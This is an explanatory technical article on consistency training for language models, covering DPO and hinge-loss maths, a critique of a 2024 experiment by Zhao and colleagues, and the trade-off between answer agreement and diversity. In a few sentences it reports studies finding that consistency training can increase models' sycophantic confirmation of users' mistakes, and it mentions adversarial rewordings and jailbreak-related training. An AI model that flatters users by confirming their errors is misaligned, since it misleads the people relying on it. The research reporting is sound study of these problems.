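# Contrastive consistency training on near-duplicate responses and its effect on response diversity

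## Background: reworded prompts, preference pairs and response diversity

Contrastive consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer however a user words a request. The trainer collects the model's answers to several wordings of one request, ranks them, and adjusts the model to make a better answer more probable than a similar but worse one. As its answers become more consistent, the model may also stop producing other good answers.

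Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) give an example of the problem in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*. In a piece of television dialogue, a mother grounds her daughter for a month, the girl says "Whatever", and the mother asks whether she would like to make it two. The researchers marked the word "two" and asked GPT-4 what it referred to, using two differently worded prompts. In one they asked for the element that the underlined number referred to, and in the other for the referent of the highlighted number. GPT-4 gave conflicting answers, one of which only repeated "two".

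Suppose that two further attempts produce full sentences, "The number refers to months" and "The number refers to friends". They differ only in the last word, and only the first is right. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, with the first response marked as preferred and the second as dispreferred. It is also a near-duplicate pair because the responses have almost the same text, although their meanings are far apart.

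How often rewording a question changes the answer depends a good deal on the model and on who picks the rewordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several checked wordings, with random sampling switched off to rule out chance. Average accuracy usually changed by five percentage points or less, but gains on some questions were cancelling losses on others. In the worst case, a very small model working on school arithmetic, 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting results. GPT-4.1 had conflicts in 15% of sets on the same benchmark. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, where rewording changed 8–23% of answers with no detectable change in accuracy.

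Stronger models' answers change less when a prompt is reworded. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write rewordings that deliberately make other models answer wrongly. After a single such rewording, GPT-5 missed between 4.5% and 9.9% of the questions it had previously got right. With ordinary paraphrases of clinical dilemmas, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time, a rate not statistically different from the 3% seen when the wording was unchanged. For models this strong, some apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be randomness.

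### The probability of a whole response

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the last token.

Products of this kind shrink very fast. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of one half, the response as a whole has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which standard 32-bit computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

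$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi$ is the model. The 200-token response now has a log probability of about −139, which a computer handles easily. Log probabilities are zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. The difference between two log probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a response whose log probability is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable.

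The sum makes it plain what is special about near-duplicates. "The number refers to months" and "The number refers to friends" have identical terms up to the last word, so the whole gap between their log probabilities comes from that word. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies an even smaller case in Qwen3-4B, an open model: the answers 17 and 15 share their first token, "1", and part ways at the second. (When the difference falls in the middle of a response, the later terms can differ as well, because each token's probability depends on everything before it.)

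The model assigns these probabilities to exact strings of tokens, so "Months" and "It means two months" each have their own probability even though they give the same answer. This affects tests that score a model by the log probability of each multiple-choice option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that scores rose by 5 to 9 points when the correct option, and only that one, was replaced with its most probable paraphrase.

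### Imitation and comparison

The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer supplies a prompt and a good response, and training raises the log probability of each token in that response. The loss, which is the number that training minimizes, is the sum above with its sign reversed.

SFT trains the model to imitate example responses. Other responses lose probability because all the probabilities must add up to one, but the loss has no term for any particular wrong answer. This is a problem when the right and wrong answers are near-duplicates. Imitating "The number refers to months" raises the probability of "The number refers to", which is also the opening of the wrong answer, "The number refers to friends". Training favours the right answer over the wrong one only at the last word, and even there the loss does not single out "friends" from the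 thousands of other possible words.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not present it as fact half the time. Faithfully imitating human text gives no way to separate the two. In their experiments on summarising forum posts, fine-tuning the SFT model further on only the responses people preferred did not significantly improve it, which suggests that choosing better texts to imitate is not enough.

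A preference pair also gives the model an example of what to avoid. The literature is split on how different the two responses should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one camp that maximises the difference in quality between them and another that wants the differences to be minimal. *DCRM* (2025) measures difference in two ways, by the number of token edits that turn one response into the other and by the difference between their log probabilities under the model before training. These measures can give different results. Our two sentences are one edit apart, but a model that interpreted the dialogue correctly would give them very different probabilities.

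### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) as a method for learning from such pairs. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to predict which responses people like, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward. A number called beta set the size of the penalty for moving away from the model's starting point.

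This two-stage problem has an exact solution on paper. The ideal model takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues ran this backwards. If the reward determines the ideal model, then one can also recover the reward from the model's probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. They then assumed, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices, that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In the difference the unknown constant cancels, and the loss is:

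$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and dispreferred responses (the "winner" and the "loser"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the collection of pairs. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually an SFT model. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is the same $\beta$ as in the earlier penalty. For each response ($i$ is $w$ or $l$), $\Delta_i$ is its log probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

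Each training step follows the gradient, raising the log probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the dispreferred response, with a weight for each pair. The weight starts at one half because the trained model and the reference model are identical at first. It approaches one if the model has moved the pair in the wrong direction, and zero once the model has moved it far enough in the right direction. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weight, the model's output could degenerate.

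Beta sets how far the model must move from the reference model to fit a preference label. For the formula to predict the labelled preference with 90% confidence, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must shift from its reference value by a factor of 9 if beta is 1, and by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, if beta is 0.1. A small beta therefore permits very large departures from the reference model, and encourages them on clear-cut pairs. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment.

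The loss depends on the gap between the trained model's log probabilities for the two responses, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. The table gives an example using the two sentences about the number, with invented log probabilities and a beta of 0.1.

| State of the model | Log probability of "…months" | Log probability of "…friends" | Change in the gap from the reference | Loss |
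|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12.0 | −11.0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Right answer up, wrong answer down | −10.0 | −13.0 | 4.0 | 0.513 |
| Both answers down | −15.0 | −18.0 | 4.0 | 0.513 |
| A small shift | −11.8 | −11.2 | 0.4 | 0.673 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, although the right answer has become about seven times as probable in the second and has lost 95% of its probability in the third. The probability that both answers lost in the third row must go to other responses, perhaps "It means two months" or nonsense, and the loss has no term for either. In the last row the loss has fallen although the wrong answer is still more probable than the right one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that DPO compares ratios to the reference model, not raw probabilities, and that both responses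 may lose probability while their ratio improves.

*ChainPrune* (2026) notes that DPO and similar losses often move the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses up or down together. When the preferred response becomes less probable even as the loss falls, researchers call it likelihood displacement. An answer can also become less probable while its odds against another answer rise, even without training. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, an edit to one internal component of Qwen3-4B raised the odds of the answer 17 against 23 by about half but made 17 itself less probable.

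The penalty for moving away from the reference model should help preserve diversity, which Rafailov and colleagues give as one reason for including it. In the ideal solution, two responses with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. But actual training uses a finite list of pairs, and the loss has no term for a good answer that appears in none of them, so nothing directly keeps that answer's probability from shifting.

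### What "diversity" can mean

Response diversity is how much a model's answers vary. The term covers four different things, because answers can vary in wording ("months", "it means months") or in meaning ("months", "friends"), and either kind of variation can occur within one prompt or across prompts. Diversity within one prompt is the variation among answers when a model gets the same prompt ten times, for example, with random sampling on, while diversity across prompts is the variation when it gets ten rewordings once each.

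One experiment can easily contain diversity both within a prompt and across prompts. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models in five alternative wordings to describe a creature from another planet, and collected ten responses to each wording. The variation among the ten responses is diversity within one prompt, and a shift from one wording to the next is diversity across prompts. Faghih and colleagues separate the two by rewording prompts without random sampling, and they warn that their results are not directly comparable with results from repeated sampling. Variety in wording and variety in meaning also need separate measures. Yu and colleagues scored their reworded questions using overlapping word sequences for wording and distances between numerical representations of sentences for meaning. They then averaged the two scores, which is fine for ranking rewordings but hides which kind of variety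 has changed.

Consistency training is meant to reduce only one of the four kinds of variation, variation in meaning across prompts, which is a fault when the question is factual. The other kinds are often harmless or welcome. Correct explanations don't all need to use the same words, and a person who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. But all four kinds come from the same set of probabilities, so training that changes one may change the others.

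Training on reworded prompts may make a model more consistent but leave it with fewer questions it can answer correctly under any wording. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on reworded factual questions with their correct answers, then tested it on eight new rewordings of each question. In one of the tests, the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. This second share fell in all eight comparisons they ran. Some of the loss may only reflect fewer lucky guesses, since a model that keeps changing its answer has more chances to hit the right one. Some of it may be knowledge that the model can no longer reach under any wording. Yu and colleagues used SFT, which does not compare answers. Zhao and colleagues added such a comparison in their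 2024 method because they did not want a model that merely mimics and lacks diversity. They hoped it would teach the model fine distinctions between similar answers without losing other good ones. Whether it does so has to be checked for each of the four kinds of diversity, because a gain in one does not imply a gain in the others.

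## The 2024 experiment that trained models to rank similar answers

Zhao and colleagues, of Baidu, Shandong University and Leiden University, published their method in March 2024. They trained four open models from 2023: the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, a chatbot, and of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. All four are long out of date, so the scores below are only of historical interest. The experiment still matters because it covers every step of contrastive consistency training, from rewording the prompts to ranking the answers. Zhao and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the ranking step improves diversity.

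### Two measures of consistency

To measure how far a model agrees with itself, Zhao and colleagues give it the same input under ten differently worded instructions and collect the ten answers. They then show GPT-4 every possible pair of answers and ask whether the two are the same or contradictory. The consistency rate (CR) is the share of pairs that agree. The maximum consistency rate (MCR) is the share of answers that belong to the largest agreeing group. For $N$ inputs with $n$ answers each, the two measures are:

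$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{a_k}{\binom{n}{2}},\qquad \mathrm{MCR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{m_k}{n}$$

Here $a_k$ is the number of agreeing pairs among the answers to input $k$, $m_k$ is the size of the largest agreeing group, and $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs that $n$ answers can form. (The formula for CR in the original counts each pair twice, which would give a perfectly consistent model a score of 2. The reported scores make sense only if each pair counts once.)

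If nine of ten answers to the question about the grounded daughter give "months" and one gives "friends", 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so CR is 36/45 = 0.80, while MCR is 9/10 = 0.90. The one differing answer therefore lowers CR by twice as much as MCR. CR also depends on how the minority divides. If six answers give "months" and four give "friends", CR is 21/45 = 0.47, but if those four all differ from one another as well, it drops to 15/45 = 0.33. MCR is 0.60 in both cases.

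Both measures depend far more on meaning than on wording. For tasks with a fixed answer, the instructions to GPT-4 require an exact match, but for free-form tasks such as writing a title, a similar meaning is enough. Neither measure isolates the effect of rewording, because Zhao and colleagues define consistency as an average over randomly sampled answers, and two such answers can disagree by chance alone.

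A perfect score is probably unattainable too, because some rewordings change the task. When Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's paraphrases, 95% were accurate. If errors are independent and an inaccurate paraphrase always changes the right answer, both paraphrases in a pair are accurate about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). A model that answered every prompt correctly as written would then score about 0.90. Faghih and colleagues later screened their rewordings with two automatic checks of meaning, which removes some of this problem.

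### Stage one: one answer under ten wordings

The training data came from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a public collection of 1,616 language tasks, including classification, extracting information and rewriting text. Each task has an expert-written instruction and, on average, about 3,100 inputs with acceptable outputs.

Zhao and colleagues used 700 tasks for training, 128 for validation and 56 for testing. They report keeping the original split between training and test tasks and taking the validation tasks from the training side. That would require 828 training tasks, but the English version of the split by Wang and colleagues has only 757, plus 119 test tasks. The extra tasks could have come from the multilingual version, which has 1,271 training tasks, or from the test side. The source matters because Wang and colleagues had removed from the training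 side any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Without a list of the tasks, a reader can't tell how unfamiliar the 56 test tasks were.

The first stage is SFT on paraphrased instructions. Language models paraphrased each task's instruction into as many as 30 versions, and the researchers sampled ten. They paired each of the ten with the same ten inputs and reference outputs, for a total of 100 training examples per task. For comparison, they ran ordinary SFT with the original instruction and 100 different inputs per task. Both versions had 70,000 examples, but the paraphrased version had a tenth as many distinct inputs.

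This stage already trains consistency by imitation. The model sees the same input ten times under different instructions and learns to produce the same reference output each time. A model that learned this perfectly would give that output however the instruction was worded. Zhao and colleagues added a second stage, in which the model learns from its own answers, to go beyond imitation.

### Stage two: grading and ranking

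After the first stage, the model answers each training input under the ten wordings, giving ten candidate answers. The same model then judges whether each candidate is the right type of answer and whether it is correct. A candidate of the wrong type gets 0, one of the right type that is incorrect gets 1, and one that is both the right type and correct gets 2. In the grounded-daughter example, "two" gets 0 because it repeats the number without saying what it refers to. "The number refers to friends" gets 1, and "The number refers to months" gets 2.

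Zhao and colleagues call these grades self-rewards and rightly stress that they needed no human preference labels or external reward model. But the grading prompt also contains the reference answer, labelled "Golden A", so the model is mostly checking its answers against the reference. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) also describes the scoring as using the gold label. The method therefore needs a reference answer for every training input and can't run as it stands on open questions that lack one.

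The researchers build preference pairs from the grades. The preferred answer must have a 2, and the dispreferred answer can have a 0 or a 1. Suppose that six of the ten candidates get a 2, three get a 1 and one gets a 0. Pairing each of the six with each of the other four gives 24 pairs. The researchers don't use the other 21 possible pairs for the ranking. Because they treat a 0 and a 1 the same way when they build pairs, the question about answer type serves only as a second check on which candidates deserve a 2.

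The candidates are alike because they answer the same input, not because the procedure selects similar pairs. Zhao and colleagues expected the model to learn "subtle differences" from them, but did not measure how close the paired answers were in text, meaning or the model's internal representation. For example, "The number refers to months" is a near-duplicate of "The number refers to friends" but much less similar to "two". The results mix near-duplicate and looser pairs in unknown proportions.

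The loss comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *RRHF* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the grade of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is its log probability under the model, so each term in the sum compares a worse answer $i$ with a better answer $j$. The second part, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, is the ordinary imitation loss on the highest-graded answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 1.

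The sum is a hinge loss. If the worse answer is more probable, the loss equals the gap between the two log probabilities, and training raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's at full strength. Once the better answer is more probable, the loss is zero and no longer pushes either probability.

DPO keeps training on a pair after the hinge loss has stopped. In the earlier invented example, the reference model gave the right answer a log probability of −12.0 and the wrong one −11.0. The hinge loss starts at 1.0 and falls to zero as soon as the two are level, when the model is still about as likely to produce "friends" as "months". At that point, DPO's weight on the pair, with a beta of 0.1, has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.475, and by the formula of Rafailov and colleagues it never reaches exactly zero. If the right answer was ahead from the beginning, the hinge loss has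 no effect, but DPO still widens the gap.

A hinge loss can include a margin, which makes training continue until the better answer leads by a set amount. *SLiC-HF* (2023), another method for learning from ranked answers, includes one. Yuan and colleagues left it out because their results were good without it and tuning it took time. Zhao and colleagues also left it out. When answers are near-duplicates, a loss without a margin does not drive the wrong one towards zero probability. This preserves the model's range of answers but leaves the wrong answer almost as likely as the similar correct one.

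Zhao and colleagues describe $p_i$ only as the conditional log probability and do not say whether they divide it by the length of the response, as Yuan and colleagues do. Suppose "The number refers to months" has five tokens and a total log probability of −12.0, and the one-token answer "two" has −4.0. Without the division, "two" scores much higher and the hinge loss is large. With it, the full sentence scores higher, at −2.4 per token, and the loss is zero. The division matters less for near-duplicates, which usually have similar lengths.

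### Results

The researchers tested consistency on the 56 held-out tasks, using ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each instruction and ten inputs per task. Consistency rose in all four models with each addition to the training. In the table, ordinary SFT is a separate comparison, and the ranking stage starts from the model in the previous column.

| CR on reworded instructions | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT with paraphrases | SFT with paraphrases, then ranking |
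|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.775 | 0.830 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.839 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.574 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.811 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.810 |

The ranking stage added about 0.05 for Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 13B but less than 0.02 for the other two. Its share of the total improvement ranged from 8% in Llama 2 7B to 54% in Llama 2 13B. There is no obvious pattern by model size or family, and Zhao and colleagues don't report repeated runs or margins of error, so the smaller gains may not be reliable.

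Their headline result is that Vicuna-13B beat GPT-4, with a CR of 0.839 against 0.830 and an MCR of 0.880 against 0.869. The CR difference is less than half a pair out of the 45 for each input. Vicuna-13B had also been trained on 700 tasks from this collection, while GPT-4 had no such training and was itself the judge. The result shows that training can make a small model about as consistent as a much larger one on familiar kinds of tasks, but not that Vicuna-13B was more consistent in general.

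Zhao and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which scores a text's overlap with a reference by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Wang and colleagues had chosen ROUGE-L because it applies to every task in such a mixed collection, and found that it ranked models much as accuracy did on classification tasks. Vicuna-13B's ROUGE-L was 0.160 before training, 0.390 after ordinary SFT, 0.401 after SFT with paraphrases and 0.419 after the ranking stage. GPT-4 scored 0.375.

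Most of that rise came from ordinary SFT, and it probably reflects format as much as ability. An untrained chatbot tends to put a one-word label inside a sentence or two, which lowers its overlap with a one-word reference. On a second test, with the original instructions and 100 inputs per task, the ranking stage raised Vicuna-13B's ROUGE-L from 0.435 to 0.442, about the same as GPT-4's 0.441.

The human ratings are more informative. The researchers compared the final Vicuna-13B with its earlier versions by grading answers themselves on the same scale of 0, 1 and 2. They looked only at cases where the two models' answers differed in text.

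| Final model compared with | Answers that differed in text | Final model better | Tie | Final model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Vicuna-13B | 83% | 48 | 44 | 8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 46% | 32 | 55 | 13 |
| SFT with paraphrases | 27% | 31 | 60 | 9 |

The last row shows the effect of the ranking stage alone. It left 73% of answers word for word the same. Most of the changes it did make had no effect on the grade, but the rest improved the answer about three times as often as they made it worse. The researchers rated the answers themselves and do not say whether they knew which model had written each one.

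The ratings also show that a model's consistency can be much higher than its accuracy. In the 83% of cases where the final model and untrained Vicuna-13B gave different answers, the final model was fully correct 44% of the time, compared with 14% for the untrained model. Even if the final model had been right in all the remaining cases, its overall accuracy would have been about 54%, well below its CR of 0.84, so some of its consistent answers must have been wrong.

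Hejabi and colleagues, who use the same pairwise measure, warn that a model can score high on it by predicting one label for everything. On one of their datasets, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, an untrained model's answers agreed with each other 85% of the time, but the model scored only 11 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of classification quality. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods to models with deliberately induced faults. Each method increased the models' tendency to confirm users' mistakes more often than it reduced it.

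### Which parts of the method mattered

Zhao and colleagues varied several parts of the method, using Vicuna-13B. The source of the grades made the largest reported difference. The final ROUGE-L was 0.419 when the model from the first stage did the grading, but 0.388 when the original, untrained Vicuna-13B graded the same kind of answers. The second score is lower than the score before the ranking stage, so a poor grader can do harm even when it has the reference answer. Grading only for correctness, without the question about answer type, gave 0.405, barely above the 0.401 from SFT with paraphrases.

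With the total amount of training held fixed, increasing the number of wordings per task from one to ten improved both consistency and ROUGE, but using 20 or 30 made them worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer training inputs left for each task. They tested this only in the first stage.

Zhao and colleagues also tried imitation weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 10 in the second stage. ROUGE was higher at 0.5 and 1 than with no imitation. One likely reason is that the hinge, like DPO, leaves room for likelihood displacement, which imitating the best answer directly counteracts. At a weight of 10 the scores dropped again, which they attribute to the model learning less from its bad answers.

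The experiment did not test imitation without ranking. In the second stage, the model trains for another three epochs (passes through the data) on the best of its own answers, which alone might raise consistency. Giving the imitation term a weight of 10 comes close to such a test, and the drop in ROUGE suggests that the ranking term contributes. But multiplying one part of the loss by ten also changes the size of the training steps, which could itself explain the drop.

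Yuan and colleagues did run the test, on dialogue about helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the ranking term lowered the average score from their reward model from −1.03 to −1.14, so ranking helped there. However, Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning a model on its own unselected outputs explained much of the improvement they saw in some faults. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra 0.012 to 0.055 in CR comes from comparing similar answers and how much from further imitation.

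### The claim about diversity

Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that in the second stage "we improve the diversity", and elsewhere that the stage helps the model "notice diversity". They never define the word. The second phrase may mean only that the model sees a range of answers during training, where SFT would show it one, and in that sense the claim is correct. But they give no evidence that the trained model's responses are more diverse, because they report no measure of response diversity, such as how many of several answers sampled for a single prompt differ in wording or meaning.

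Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that one kind of diversity fell. A higher CR means that answers to reworded prompts vary less in meaning, which was the aim. But the test tasks included free-form ones such as writing titles, where two different titles can both be good, and they don't report results for those tasks separately.

The loss partly protects variety. Two answers that both get a 2 are tied, so they never form a pair, and training never makes one less probable for being different from the other. For example, "The number refers to months" and "It means two months" can both stay probable. The grading instructions also help, since a free-form answer can count as correct if it is fluent and plausible, even when it doesn't match the reference. By contrast, in a dataset where people must choose between two good answers, one is always marked as dispreferred. The loss also has no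 margin, so training doesn't push a pair further apart once it is in the right order.

The imitation term has the opposite effect. In the example with six correct candidates, it trains the model to copy one of them and gives the other five no direct support. (Zhao and colleagues do not say how they choose among tied candidates.) The imitation loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer with certainty, so every other answer, good or bad, tends to lose probability. The imitation term also gains relative importance as training goes on, because a pair's hinge term drops to zero once the pair is in the right order. When all the pairs for an input are in order, the model trains only on the answer being copied. If all ten candidates for an input are correct, this happens from the start.

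So as the second stage succeeds, it increasingly consists of imitation, although it was supposed to do more than that. The size of the net effect on diversity within one prompt depends on how probable the other good answers were to begin with and how long training continues. The published scores aren't enough to determine it. After the ranking stage, 73% of answers stayed identical, which suggests that the stage changed the model fairly little, but one answer per prompt gives no information about the alternatives the model might have produced.

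Yuan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from the original use of this loss. They found that a trained model's average reward came close to the average for the best candidates it had learned from. In one typical run, the candidates averaged −1.30, the best candidate for each prompt averaged −0.95, and the trained model scored −1.02. They describe the method as learning from the best of several samples, and note that this reduces the variance of the rewards. When they repeated the cycle of sampling and training, the spread of rewards among the training responses fell from 0.66 in the first round to 0.56 in the third, even though two of the six responses to each prompt were fixed responses from the dataset.

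This narrows the quality of responses but not necessarily their content, since ten different story ideas can all earn a high reward. A more aggressive version of the method did harm content. When Yuan and colleagues drew fresh samples from the model throughout training, the reward rose sharply to 0.34, but the model began giving friendly, meaningless replies full of thanks and offers of help. A penalty for moving away from the starting model largely fixed this. Zhao and colleagues drew their candidates before the ranking stage rather than during it, which makes this problem less likely.

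Zhao and colleagues also do not say which wording of the instruction they use when they compute $p_i$ and $p_j$, and the choice affects both consistency and diversity. The ten candidates come from ten different wordings, and a response's probability depends on the prompt. Suppose wording A produced "months" and wording B produced "friends". If they score each answer under the wording that produced it, training raises the probability of "months" under A and lowers the probability of "friends" under B. Training then does not directly teach the model to answer "months" under B, and the probability that "friends" loses there could go to any other answer.

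If both answers are instead scored under B, the model learns to prefer the right answer under the wording that led to the mistake, which trains agreement across wordings much more directly. It also trains the model to give one wording's answer to another, so the imitation term can spread a single phrasing across all ten. A shared wording seems more likely because the researchers adapted existing DPO code, and DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, but that wording could be A, B or the original instruction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) specifies the prompt used in its DPO comparison. The preferred response comes from a clean prompt and the dispreferred response from a version with misleading text added, and training uses the misleading version for both.

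## What the mathematics says about agreement, preference and diversity

The consistency rate (CR) used by Zhao and colleagues reflects both the effect of rewording and chance. A short calculation separates the two and shows how a model can become more consistent just by becoming less diverse.

### The chance that two answers agree

Sort a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "The number refers to months" and "It means two months" count as one. Let $p(c)$ be the probability of an answer with meaning $c$ under one wording of a request, and $q(c)$ its probability under another. If the model samples the two answers independently, both have meaning $c$ with probability $p(c)q(c)$. The chance that they agree is the sum over all meanings:

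$$A(p,q)=\sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

If wording has no effect on a model's responses, then $p=q$ and the sum becomes $\sum_c p(c)^2$. This is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from one distribution coincide. One minus the collision probability is the Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use to measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to different species. In this case, agreement across prompts and diversity of meaning within one prompt add up to one, so one can rise only if the other falls.

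Suppose a user asks for a story idea, and the model gives one of five good ideas, each equally likely under every wording. Its expected agreement between two wordings is 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2, even though rewording doesn't change the probabilities. A model that always gives the same idea scores 1.

CR estimates the same quantity. In the earlier example, nine of ten answers gave "months" and one gave "friends", so the squared shares add up to 0.82, while CR was 0.80. The sum of squares is slightly too high because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself. In *Waste Not, Want Not*, De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) derive a correction for labels with two values. Here it gives (10 × 0.82 − 1)/9 = 0.80.

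When wording does matter, agreement splits into two parts:

$$\sum_c p(c)q(c)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_c p(c)^2+\sum_c q(c)^2\Big)-\tfrac12\sum_c\big(p(c)-q(c)\big)^2$$

Agreement equals the average collision probability within each wording minus the effect of rewording. Suppose a model answers "months" 90% of the time under wording A but only 10% of the time under wording B. The average collision probability is 0.82 and the effect of rewording is 0.64, so agreement is 0.18. If training moves both wordings to 50/50, the effect of rewording disappears and agreement rises to 0.50. If training then makes the model answer "months" every time under both wordings, agreement rises to 1, and all of this second gain comes from lost diversity within each wording.

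Rewarding agreement between sampled answers encourages the second kind of gain. With wording A fixed at a 60/40 split, training can adjust only wording B. If B's split matches A's exactly, agreement is 0.52, but if B always gives A's more common answer, agreement is 0.60. A tester can tell the two kinds of gain apart by also sampling each wording several times, which measures the first part directly.

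### A model that answered "Yes" to everything

A trainer can instead aim for matching probabilities, commonly by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_c p(c)\log\big(p(c)/q(c)\big)$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The model with five equally likely story ideas already has a loss of zero, so this objective doesn't push it to drop any of them. But a model that gives one answer to everything also has a loss of zero.

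Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. They trained it on pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with a loss that averaged the KL divergence in both directions. Within the first pass through the data, the model began to answer "Yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell to chance, or 50%, because the answer to half of their 158 test questions is "yes".

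Adding an ordinary loss term for the correct answer fixed this. After training, paraphrasing a test question changed the answer 4.4% of the time, down from 14.6% before. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan call the collapse a fundamental limitation of self-consistency objectives without supervision. They are right in the sense that such a loss is equally low for a good consistent model and a useless one. But collapse isn't inevitable, because a model that ignored wording and kept its accuracy would also have had a loss of zero. The constant answer was presumably easier to reach, perhaps especially because the task had only two possible answers. The damage was also worse than a loss of diversity within one prompt, because the model stopped giving different answers to different questions.

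A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can take a similar shortcut by collapsing onto one answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes leaving the answer out of the loss, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before it. The paper's proof that this prevents collapse really shows only that collapse is heavily penalized. It assumes that a collapsing model must change a fixed fraction of its reasoning tokens, so that the penalty grows with the length of the reasoning. The penalty would be much smaller for a model that could collapse by changing a few tokens near the end.

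A constant answer would do badly under Zhao and colleagues' method, because it would not match the reference answer for most inputs.

### Agreement without narrower distributions

The trade-off between agreement and diversity holds only if the model samples its answers independently. De Mijolla and colleagues avoid it by using the same random numbers for different prompts. To choose a token, their method draws a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the largest value of $\log p_i+g_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$. Each token is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$, so any single response is as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling. But when two prompts share the same random numbers, a token with a large $g_i$ has an advantage in both.

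For a single choice, de Mijolla and colleagues prove that both prompts produce option $k$ with probability

$$P(\text{both choose }k)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq k}\max\left(\dfrac{p_i}{p_k},\,\dfrac{q_i}{q_k}\right)}$$

If $p=q$, this reduces to $p_k$, and the total over all options is 1. The model with five story ideas would then give the same idea under every wording, but each idea would still be equally likely whenever new random numbers were drawn. If one wording gives "months" 60% of the time and "friends" 40%, and the other wording gives the reverse, independent sampling gives an agreement of 0.48 and shared numbers give 0.80. No other way of correlating the samples can exceed 0.80, because both prompts can give "months" together at most 40% of the time, and "friends" at most 40%. The remaining 20% is disagreement caused by the rewording itself.

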